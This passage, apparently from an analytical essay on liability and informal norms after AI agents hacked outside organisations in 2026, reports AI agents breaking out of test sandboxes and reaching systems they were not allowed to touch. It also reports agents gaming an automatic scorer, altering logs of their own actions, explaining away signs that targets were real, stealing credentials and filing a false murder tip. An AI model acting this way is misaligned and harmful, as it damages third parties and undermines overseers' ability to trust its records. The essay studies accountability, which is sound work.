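| Value of the business to the lab | Value of the business to the victim | Least the victim will accept | Most the lab will pay | Halfway |
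|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $5 million | $10 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| $5 million | $13 million | $2 million | $30 million | $16 million |
| $5 million | $25 million | The victim will not sue | The lab can refuse | Nothing |

The payment falls from $30 million to $20 million when the lab needs the victim less, although the harm and the law are the same. It falls again when the victim needs the lab more. In the last row it drops to nothing, because a lawsuit would gain the victim $15 million but lose it $25 million of business. The lab can work this out, so it has no reason to believe a threat to sue. A victim that cannot raise the $5 million for a lawsuit is just as badly off, however little it needs the lab.

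Hugging Face was probably not in the last row. It hosts models from many companies and had investigated the break-in with a model unconnected to OpenAI, so it could have managed without OpenAI's goodwill. The obstacle was more likely the money and time a lawsuit would take. The last row better fits, for example, a small firm whose only product runs on a lab's models. If that lab's agent broke into its systems, the firm might also thank the lab for its help, but its thanks might be even less voluntary than Delangue's.

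Real firms may pay more than these figures, since managers can feel responsible for harm, as the ranchers did, or want to avoid bad publicity. The model also assumes that both sides agree on each side's odds of winning in court. But nobody could estimate those odds well after the first break-in of its kind, and a lab that thought it would win had even less reason to pay.

### A richer owner

On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*, the sale should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. Delangue had approached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the summer because he thought Hugging Face needed more computing power, support and visibility to keep growing. Nusca (2026) recalls in *It's official* that a year earlier the company had reportedly turned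 down $500 million from Nvidia to protect its independence.

The break-in does not seem to have caused the sale, since the reasons Delangue gave were about growth. It did not ruin the company's value either. In 2025 Hugging Face refused an investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion, and after the attack Nvidia agreed to pay far more, although demand for open models had grown in the meantime.

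As part of Nvidia, Hugging Face could easily afford a lawsuit and would need less computing power from OpenAI. On the figures above, both changes should raise the payment. But Nvidia would then decide whether to sue, and Nusca lists OpenAI among the major Nvidia customers that are developing their own chips to rely less on Nvidia's. Nvidia would be unlikely to risk losing a customer of that size over the $100 million that Delangue asked for, which is less than 1% of the purchase price.

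Nvidia could instead put pressure on OpenAI privately, since labs want its chips. Pressure from an important supplier might achieve more than a lawsuit, and it would resemble the ranchers' practice of letting a debt in one matter settle a debt in another. But Nvidia might use its influence to get something for itself, and the defenders for whom Delangue wanted computing power would get nothing. Other victims could use this method only if they also had a supplier that the lab depended on.

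Hugging Face remains a separate company until the sale closes, and it could still pursue its claim. But it now has a reason to avoid harming its buyer's relationship with a customer.

### Cooperation, or little choice

The main argument for calling this settlement a success is its speed. The agents' attack ended on 13 July, and by the end of the month defenders elsewhere could read a detailed account of how it had worked. They could also learn from Hugging Face's trouble with the commercial models, and have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. OpenAI reported the software flaws that its agents had exploited, and the company that makes the software fixed them. If Hugging Face had sued in July, lawyers on both sides would probably have advised their clients to say much less. By contrast, the engineers harmed by the no-poaching agreements waited years for the companies'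 emails to come out in court.

Delangue's preference for cooperation also looks sincere. His company's business is sharing AI models openly, and his statement of 21 July repeated an argument for openness that he had made for years. He asked for computing power for other people to use, which suggests that recovering his own losses was not his main aim.

The less flattering reading is that Hugging Face took what it could get. Delangue's requests became more insistent over the summer. In early August he told Forlini that he was not sure why any leading lab would not constantly monitor its agents, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". By 26 August he wanted the law to require companies to publish their agents' traces, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. He would have had less reason to want such a law if Hugging Face had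 obtained the traces by asking, though he may also have been thinking of future victims.

Each reading explains part of what happened. Both companies wanted to find out how the agents had got in and to close the gaps, and they cooperated quickly and well on that work. But only Hugging Face stood to gain from a complete release of the traces or a large grant of computing power, and OpenAI decided how much to give. Unequal power mattered mainly when the companies wanted different things, which is also when a victim most needs a rule.

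### How well the arrangement worked

The settlement did best at establishing the facts. OpenAI first said that the models were looking for the test's solutions. An outside review by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another on an improvised message board. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not properly earned. OpenAI now agrees that most of the agents already had the answers. The review was valuable because it corrected the company that had commissioned it, and it took about a month.

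The reviewers also found that agents had worked on altering the logs of their own actions, which makes the traces less reliable as evidence. A victim who receives them still needs someone to check that they are complete and compare them with records the agents could not reach.

The reviewers depended on OpenAI's consent throughout their work, which covered 7 to 13 July. In their joint report, METR (2026) and Redwood Research write that OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI behaved well here, but it could have declined. Redwood also notes that the reviewers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and that checking its claims was not part of their task.

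Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt, the instructions that the company's staff gave the agents. This omission matters particularly for deciding who was at fault, and a court could have ordered OpenAI to produce the prompt.

Compensation is harder to judge, because Hugging Face has not put a figure on its losses. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and pay forensic specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether OpenAI's technical help and the use of its models were worth as much as the clean-up cost. If OpenAI never provides the computing power, Hugging Face may have paid for most of the clean-up itself.

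OpenAI did bear costs of its own. By early August it had spent 3 million hours of computing time on the investigation. Experts told Forlini this was worth $4 million to $15 million, although some of it may have come out of the existing research budget. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also paused some training for two weeks and adopted safeguards that add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Such expenses might make any lab more careful. But OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face case, and it has also attributed them to the abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It released that model in early September, about six weeks after the admission.

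Most of this spending would have been the same if the victim had been an obscure company or had lost ten times as much, so it is a poor substitute for liability. A lab that pays for its investigations and safeguards, but not for the damage to others, still has too little reason to prevent that damage. OpenAI admitted in its report that it had missed earlier warning signs, but it offered no payment with the admission.

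Other labs could see that OpenAI earned some praise for admitting its part quickly, letting outsiders examine the evidence and publishing a long account. METR called the reviewers' access an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations, though no lab has to follow it. But the episode gave other labs almost no guidance on what a lab owes its victim. OpenAI did not publicly accept the request for $100 million or explain why it was too high, so the next victim cannot tell whether to ask for more, less or something else.

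On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic announced that it had searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had done much the same as OpenAI's agents.

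## July to October 2026: further incidents and the limits of forgiveness

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. All three cases arose from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did.

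OpenAI (2026) disclosed a further break-in on 4 August, and Meta disclosed one the next day. On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth case, which its first search had missed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed three cases on 18 September. All of these incidents happened in tests that the labs had bought from Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up.

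| Lab and date of break-in | Whose systems | Who found out | When the victim learned | What the lab publicly offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic, 23–24 July | From 27 July, about three months after the earliest case; one was still out of reach on 30 July | Help with repairs |
| Anthropic, January | An unnamed third party | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September, at least six months later | Notice only |
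| OpenAI, date not public | The owner of a website | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | Notice only |
| Meta, date not public | An unnamed company | Probably Irregular, in late July | By mid-August, according to Irregular | Nothing |
| Google, May | Three unnamed companies | Probably Irregular, in late July | By 18 September, probably at least two months later | Notice only |

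The damage varied. In Anthropic's most serious case, a model took login credentials from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. Another Claude model, Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's model changed another company's internal systems. Google's model, Gemini, guessed passwords at one company and used publicly available credentials to get into two others. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini did no damage and stopped once it determined that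 the companies were real.

Hugging Face had detected the break-in to its systems and could bargain over it in public, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed theirs. A company cannot forgive or punish a break-in it does not know about, so for months these victims could not take part in any norm. None of the labs named them or announced a payment, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) remarked that none of the labs had publicly apologised either.

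### A supplier that four labs shared

Meta said that Irregular had given Meta's model internet access through a misconfiguration. Irregular replied that Anthropic had already disclosed the same fault, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) nevertheless sent her questions to Meta. She was concerned about how Meta contained its models and who there could authorise a test with reduced safeguards.

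Both the labs and Irregular could have prevented the break-ins. Irregular admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it gave a fictional target a name that turned out to belong to a real website. It had also left internet access on. But Anthropic's instructions did not say which systems were off limits, and neither company was monitoring the tests closely enough to notice. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

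A victim would struggle to use any of this, because it has no contract with the lab or with Irregular and cannot see what they promised each other. The lab and Irregular can each truthfully say that the other might have stopped the attack. Courts have rules for dividing a loss between two careless parties, but AI firms have no custom for doing so.

Because the labs shared a supplier, several of them could also harm the same victim. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers targeted the same real website. Models from two or more rival labs may therefore have broken into the site without its owner knowing. If the owner later finds data missing, it will need all the labs' records to work out whose model took it.

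Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with Irregular. The labs needed its help to investigate, and dropping an experienced tester could have made later tests worse. Anthropic instead set conditions for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers must by default cut off the internet and check that it is off before each test. They must also monitor the model in real time and state what it may attack. This private ordering by contract will probably prevent more harm than excluding Irregular would have, but it gives nothing to the companies that Claude had already broken into.

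Anthropic's explanation of its own part changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had apparently mistaken the internet for a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original attack with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The July explanation puts much of the blame on whoever set up the test, while the September one puts more of it on Anthropic, which trained the model.

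### What OpenAI's staff saw from late May

OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so it could not blame an outside tester. OpenAI also disclosed on 26 August that some staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. In late May, OpenAI says, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to the message board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

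On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal software library they were using as their board. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, but the leaders in charge did not know about the board. They blocked one route, rebuilt the library and let the hacking tests resume. By 8 July the agents were online again, and two days later they had working credentials for Hugging Face.

Earlier knowledge matters because negligence depends on what a company could foresee. OpenAI could only imagine the risk of an escape to the internet until late May, when its own employees watched one happen. Agency law generally treats what employees learn in their work as known to their employer, so it may not help OpenAI that its security leaders were unaware. The failure to tell them may itself count as negligence. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026),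 Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares such cases to keeping a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, though Nelson was not sure that the models were quite that dangerous.

OpenAI has a partial defence. An agent's misuse of an internal library does not make it obvious that the agent will break into another company, and staff responded in July based on what they knew. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the investigators' theory at the time was very different from what the company knows now. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

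Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, would be hard to establish because nothing published shows that anyone understood the danger and went ahead anyway. Carelessness is easier to argue. WIRED quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, so the July break-in looks less like an accident than it did when OpenAI first announced it.

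Delangue thanked OpenAI and made his requests at least a month before OpenAI published this history. In Shasta County, Tom Hailey went to a lawyer after the block of salt showed that the trespass was deliberate. A victim who forgives in the first week may badly misunderstand what happened. Anthropic's victims faced the same risk, because the first public account left out the deleted records and the doubts about the models' reasoning.

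### How a count changes the case for forgiveness

Forgiving a single accident makes sense because even a careful lab can have one. Several accidents are harder to explain as bad luck. Suppose, with invented figures, that one lab in five is careless, and that the chance of a break-in each year is 25% at a careless lab and 5% at a careful one.

Out of 100 labs, 20 are careless, and about five of them will have a break-in this year. About four of the 80 careful labs will too. Someone who knows only that a lab has had one break-in should therefore think it 56% likely that the lab is careless. That is close to even odds, so a victim who wants to stay on good terms with the lab may reasonably let the matter go. After break-ins in two successive years, the chance that the lab is careless rises to 86%, and after three it is 97%, so a penalty that would have been unfair after the first break-in becomes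 easy to justify.

These figures assume that someone is counting all the break-ins. If three victims each know only about their own, each will treat it as the lab's first offence, put the chance at 56% and forgive. Ranchers did not have this problem with Frank Ellis, because the people whose grass his cattle ate were neighbours and told each other about it.

The calculation also assumes that the break-ins are independent. Three break-ins caused by the same faulty test are little more evidence of carelessness than a single break-in. Irregular relied on this point when it wrote that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", because they came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that incidents with the same root cause are still separate.

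Counting causes is the right way to judge how careful a company was, but deciding what it owes requires counting victims, since a victim that has lost data is no better off because the same fault hurt someone else. Irregular's claim is doubtful even as a count of causes. Anthropic says that its three original incidents involved three different scenarios, and only one of them depended on the borrowed name. The cases shared an open internet connection that went unnoticed from January to July. A fault that lasts half a year is some evidence of carelessness, both by Irregular and by the lab that was not checking.

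### Who keeps the count

The simplest public tally adds up the victims that each lab reported in Irregular's tests and comes to nine. The true number could be lower, because some companies may have been counted more than once, or higher, because no outsider has been able to check. The tally leaves out Hugging Face, and public and non-profit systems that agents reached in other incidents.

Irregular was the obvious firm to count such cases, since it had worked with all four labs. It said they made up fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but did not say how many cases or simulations there had been. It also wrote in mid-August that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, although Google had not yet done so. A supplier has good commercial reasons to keep its customers' secrets, as the New York diamond club did for members who paid their debts, but such secrecy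 stops outsiders from recognising repeat offences.

The labs can count their own incidents, but doing so is difficult. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and staff found them in August only while collecting records for METR, the outside reviewer. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic, but the other labs have not described a search on this scale.

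Independent lists are less reliable. The OECD runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, and at least three of its entries cover Meta's one break-in. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's system, but OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the break-in with an unrelated court case about children's mental health. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) created a blog tag to keep track of accidental cyberattacks.

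The law does not yet fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market. The duty therefore did not cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which was never on the market.

Because so much depends on the labs' own reports, penalties that rise with each offence could backfire by giving repeat offenders more reason to hide the next one. Suppose a lab pays $10 million for its first reported break-in, $20 million for its second and $30 million for its third. If it hides a break-in, it has a one-in-ten chance of being found out and paying a larger penalty, P, so silence costs it P/10 on average. The lab will report its first break-in if P is more than $100 million, but it will report its third only if P is more than $300 million.

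One answer is to treat incidents leniently when a lab reports them promptly and penalise the lab heavily when it hides them. A lab that reports a break-in should still compensate the victim, or it could keep harming companies cheaply as long as it reported each incident. Under the present arrangement, the labs have announced no payments to victims, and the worst known consequence of staying silent is bad publicity.

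### A norm forming, or a failure to deter

On the more hopeful reading, OpenAI's disclosure started a custom. It prompted Anthropic to review its records, and Anthropic's findings led to an investigation at Irregular. Two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI about another break-in. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other labs to conduct similar reviews. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's admission, three labs had acknowledged break-ins. This is roughly how a norm would begin, with firms copying one another's good conduct and saying that others should do the same.

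Google fits this account badly. Irregular says it told the relevant labs in late July, but Google did not confirm its incidents until seven weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Readers could have guessed Google's involvement sooner, because ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had noted that Irregular listed Google as a customer. Meta is a doubtful case, because Mann's report, based on unnamed sources, appeared at about the same time as Meta's statement. Only Anthropic clearly searched for incidents and announced them when no one else was about to.

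These cases therefore support a custom narrower than full disclosure. Labs tell the victims once they know, and repair the faulty test, but they may wait to tell the public until someone else is about to. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that there was still no clear standard for reporting such behaviour by models, and said it was working on a framework (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

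The dates are weaker evidence than the run of headlines for the less hopeful reading, that labs kept having break-ins because admitting one had so few consequences for them. The rush after 21 July was mostly of discoveries rather than new break-ins. Anthropic's incidents began in January. Google's happened in May, before OpenAI had disclosed anything, so a disclosure in July cannot have deterred them. OpenAI and Meta have not dated their cases in Irregular's tests.

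One hacking test is known to have begun after news of the first break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, started it on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests two days before the exercise began. The news had not yet made every tester more careful, but the institute had had only four days to respond and, unlike a company, had no customers to lose.

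Before July, labs already had reason to fear bad publicity and lawsuits, yet for months they did not check whether supposedly offline tests were really offline. Once Anthropic looked, it found its first three cases in two days.

Tests that labs ran after the summer will provide better evidence on deterrence. The risk remains, since in Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. After four labs' disclosures, a lab that leaves such a model with an unchecked internet connection will find it much harder to call the result an accident.

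## May to October 2026: victims outside the AI industry

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. In September 2026 researchers and officials reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked websites while doing ordinary research, such as looking up public statistics. The agents resorted to hacking when they had trouble getting the data, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *New York Times* and findings by Transluce, a research lab. Almost any organisation with a website could become a victim in this way, including many that do no business with an AI lab and so have none to withdraw.

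| Victim | What the agents did | When the lab told the victim | Apology or remedy made public | Victim's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Flooded it with packages and tried to steal users' keys | Not by 11 September, four months later, according to researchers | None reported | Closed sign-ups for four days; later said it could not tell who wrote the packages |
| Services Australia, June | Broke into a statistics site | After 84 days | Apology, funding for cyber defences, a local task force | Public complaint by the prime minister |
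| University of New Mexico and Data USA, May to June | Probed for flaws | Not public | None reported | None reported |
| Philadelphia police, July | Submitted a false tip about a murder | After 81 days | Changes to training and testing | Public complaint and a meeting |
| Other sites in Anthropic's October report | Ran commands, submitted forms, got around restrictions | Government agencies by 9 October | Changes to training and testing | Some asked Anthropic not to name them |

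### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of ready-made code packages for the programming language Ruby. In May, newly created accounts flooded it with junk. A board member of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the library, called this a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026). Security companies could not see the campaign's purpose, because the packages were collecting public information, such as the agendas of London council meetings.

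In September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) gave a probable account of what had happened. Agents had uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems on 11 and 12 May. A related site, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for new packages, and the agents hid code in theirs that made the site's servers fetch the council pages. They also tried to use an unreported flaw to steal API keys, which let a program act on a user's account. The researchers do not know whether the agents succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later, after it was discovered independently. If OpenAI had been watching its agents closely enough to warn RubyGems in May, users' keys might have been at risk for days instead of months.

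The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they relied on the packages themselves. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more convinced by the resemblance to an earlier case, in which agents edited disused wikis and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI then confirmed its agents were involved at RubyGems too, and said that their work was benign. The task may have been benign, but it took up hours of the security team's time and shut out new users for four days.

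Willison sees two possible reasons why RubyGems had not heard from OpenAI. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or it found the attack and decided not to tell the victim. Only the second would be a refusal to follow a norm of disclosure. The first would mean that the norm does little for victims the lab has not yet found. No published evidence shows which explanation is correct.

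Even a lab that wants to admit what its agents did to an abandoned website, such as one of the disused wikis, may find nobody to tell.

### Australian government websites

On 18 June an experimental OpenAI model broke into a statistics site belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The model was trying to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria. OpenAI's later statement, much of which appears in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, says that the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It did not reach any patient's records.

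Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, at a public address for reporting security flaws. The agency's staff read the email the next afternoon during a daily check. The prime minister's office heard about the incident a week after that.

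OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It resembled a coordinated disclosure, except that OpenAI's model had used the flaw to break in. This resemblance may help explain why neither side hurried. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

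OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. Marles said that Altman did not mention the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the break-in public on 23 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had told the government very late and had relied on an email to a generic inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

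OpenAI apologised five days after Albanese spoke, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company promised funding to improve cyber defences and set up a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the break-in "should not have happened" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026)).

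OpenAI's agents had reached three other Australian agencies. They obtained system settings and logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and used an exposed key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to get past access controls. OpenAI said this case did not meet its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That threshold may be reasonable, but OpenAI set it alone, so the institute had no say in what it would be told.

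### A university library and a police tip line

Transluce found further cases in the records of urlquery.net, a service for scanning web addresses, which agents had used to get around limits on what they could reach. The agents had sent hostile requests to the University of New Mexico's digital library and to Data USA, a site that publishes public statistics. Some requests attempted SQL injection, which passes commands to a database through an input such as a search box. The requests were few, and Transluce found no evidence that they worked. OpenAI confirmed these incidents. Smalley and Greig add that OpenAI's agents tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website, and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation from the people training them.

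Similar traffic through urlquery.net continued until at least 16 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. The researchers cannot be sure whose agents sent all of it.

One of Anthropic's own cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. On 18 July the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and leaving the name and contact details blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so it did not waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on anyone.

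Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic published its own account two days later. The police replied in a public statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They also met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

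Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a token or a fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

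Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but without names, outsiders cannot check the company's judgement of the harm, and users of the affected sites cannot find out whether the harm concerns them.

### People whose data another company held

Some outsiders never had an agent on their own systems, including the users whose exposed credentials let the agents into Hugging Face and anyone whose private code or data the agents took from its servers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also mentions third parties whose exposed credentials aided the attack. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, notes that the downloads raise new questions about whether developers are liable under intellectual property law for what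 their agents copy.

A settlement is a contract, which generally binds only the parties who agree to it. If Hugging Face accepted computing power from OpenAI in exchange for a promise not to sue, it would give up only its own claims. Other owners of code that the agents copied could still sue, unless they had authorised Hugging Face to settle on their behalf. The non-profit that sued OpenAI in September did not need Hugging Face's permission either. Constantin reports that the non-profit argues it was itself harmed, because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack.

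In practice, though, a settlement between two firms can leave these people with nothing. If a break-in costs a hosting company $2 million and costs 10,000 of its users $500 each, the lab could repay the company in full, to both firms' satisfaction, and still cover less than 30% of the $7 million loss. No user will hire a lawyer over $500. The engineers in the no-poaching case got money only because they could combine their claims in one lawsuit, and they could do that only once they knew about the agreements.

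The two firms may also gain by keeping the users ignorant. Suppose that if the users found out, they would recover their $5 million from the lab, and the hosting company would lose another $1 million as customers left. Silence then saves the two firms $6 million between them. If the lab adds $2 million to the settlement in return for confidentiality, each firm ends up $3 million better off than if the users had found out, at the users' expense. The lab could also ask the hosting company for an indemnity (a promise to cover any claims its users bring), which would give the company another reason to tell them little. Many places require companies by law to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but those laws may not cover a stolen piece of code.

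There is no evidence that any lab made such a bargain in 2026, and Hugging Face announced its break-in before it knew who was responsible. The danger is that outsiders could not tell such a bargain from a lab respecting a victim's wish for privacy. The bargain would also benefit the parties to it, as whalers' rules benefited whalers while they depleted the whale population.

### Why outsiders get less from informal norms

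In the inequality for diamond dealers, the most a firm will pay depends on V, the profit it would lose if others stopped dealing with it. A university library or a police tip line buys little or nothing from a lab, so its withdrawal would barely reduce the lab's profit. The Philadelphia site was a victim only because it was randomly selected. Such victims also can't expect to be forgiven in return later, as the ranchers did, because they have no agents that might stray into a lab's systems.

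Other people could punish the lab on the victims' behalf. Programmers who use RubyGems are the sort of people who buy AI coding tools, and labs want their goodwill. But each programmer would have to give up a useful tool because of harm to a shared library, and would achieve almost nothing alone. The merchants in the Champagne model had a better reason to shun a defaulter, because someone who had cheated one trader was likely to cheat the next. A paying customer can infer much less from an agent's raid on RubyGems about whether the lab will treat customers honestly. Labs may therefore have good reputations among the firms they deal with while repeatedly harming others.

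Outsiders also need to know that something happened and who did it. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police knew nothing until the labs wrote to them. RubyGems noticed the attack at once but did not know where it came from, even though its security team understands software far better than most victims would. Outside researchers could trace the attack because the packages were public and the agents had put their maker's initials in the package names. Transluce likewise relied on records kept by a scanning service. If an agent damaged a small charity's website, the charity would probably have no such clues and no one who could interpret them, and it might blame an ordinary criminal.

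The delays partly fit this account. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it concluded that its models were probably responsible. It told Services Australia at least 29 days after recording the incident there, and it had still not told RubyGems four months after the attack on the library. Belonging to the industry may have helped Hugging Face hear sooner, but its own investigation also helped, and the attack was recent. The other incidents were old, and OpenAI had to find them among a vast number of runs. A lab can also reasonably want to understand such an incident before it alarms a government.

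### Weak outsiders and strong ones

The labs did more for some outsiders than simple self-interest would predict. Anthropic had no commercial reason to tell the Philadelphia police about a tip that had gone into a spam folder, and the police had no obvious way to discover its source. This is the best evidence from these months that a norm of notification might extend beyond the industry, but it is limited. Anthropic was about to publish its report after a summer of scandal and was briefing the White House on cases involving government agencies, so hiding this one might have been riskier than admitting it.

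Australia did better than most victims inside the industry. OpenAI apologised and promised money within three weeks of sending its email, whereas Delangue asked for computing power in July and no grant had been announced by late August. Being an outsider matters less for a powerful victim such as a government, which can hold an inquiry, investigate a possible offence or change the law. Information Age reports that the affair gave Australia's government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI's apology is therefore better evidence of what the threat of state action can achieve than of a custom that protects outsiders. The company had known about the break-in for at least six weeks before Albanese spoke, and it apologised only afterwards.

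Even so, Australia's power helped mainly after it had the facts. It did not detect the break-in, it waited 84 days for notice, and its own officials then took more than a week to tell the prime minister's office. It also could not get the witness it might have wanted most, as OpenAI sent Kwon instead of Altman. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) says Altman's absence let the company avoid the full glare of publicity.

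A democratic government also cannot easily keep a settlement secret. The documents show that officials worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready, so they too wanted to control the news. But a senator asked for the correspondence, and a minister released it on 23 November. Users of a private company have no comparable way to obtain its emails with a lab, short of a lawsuit.

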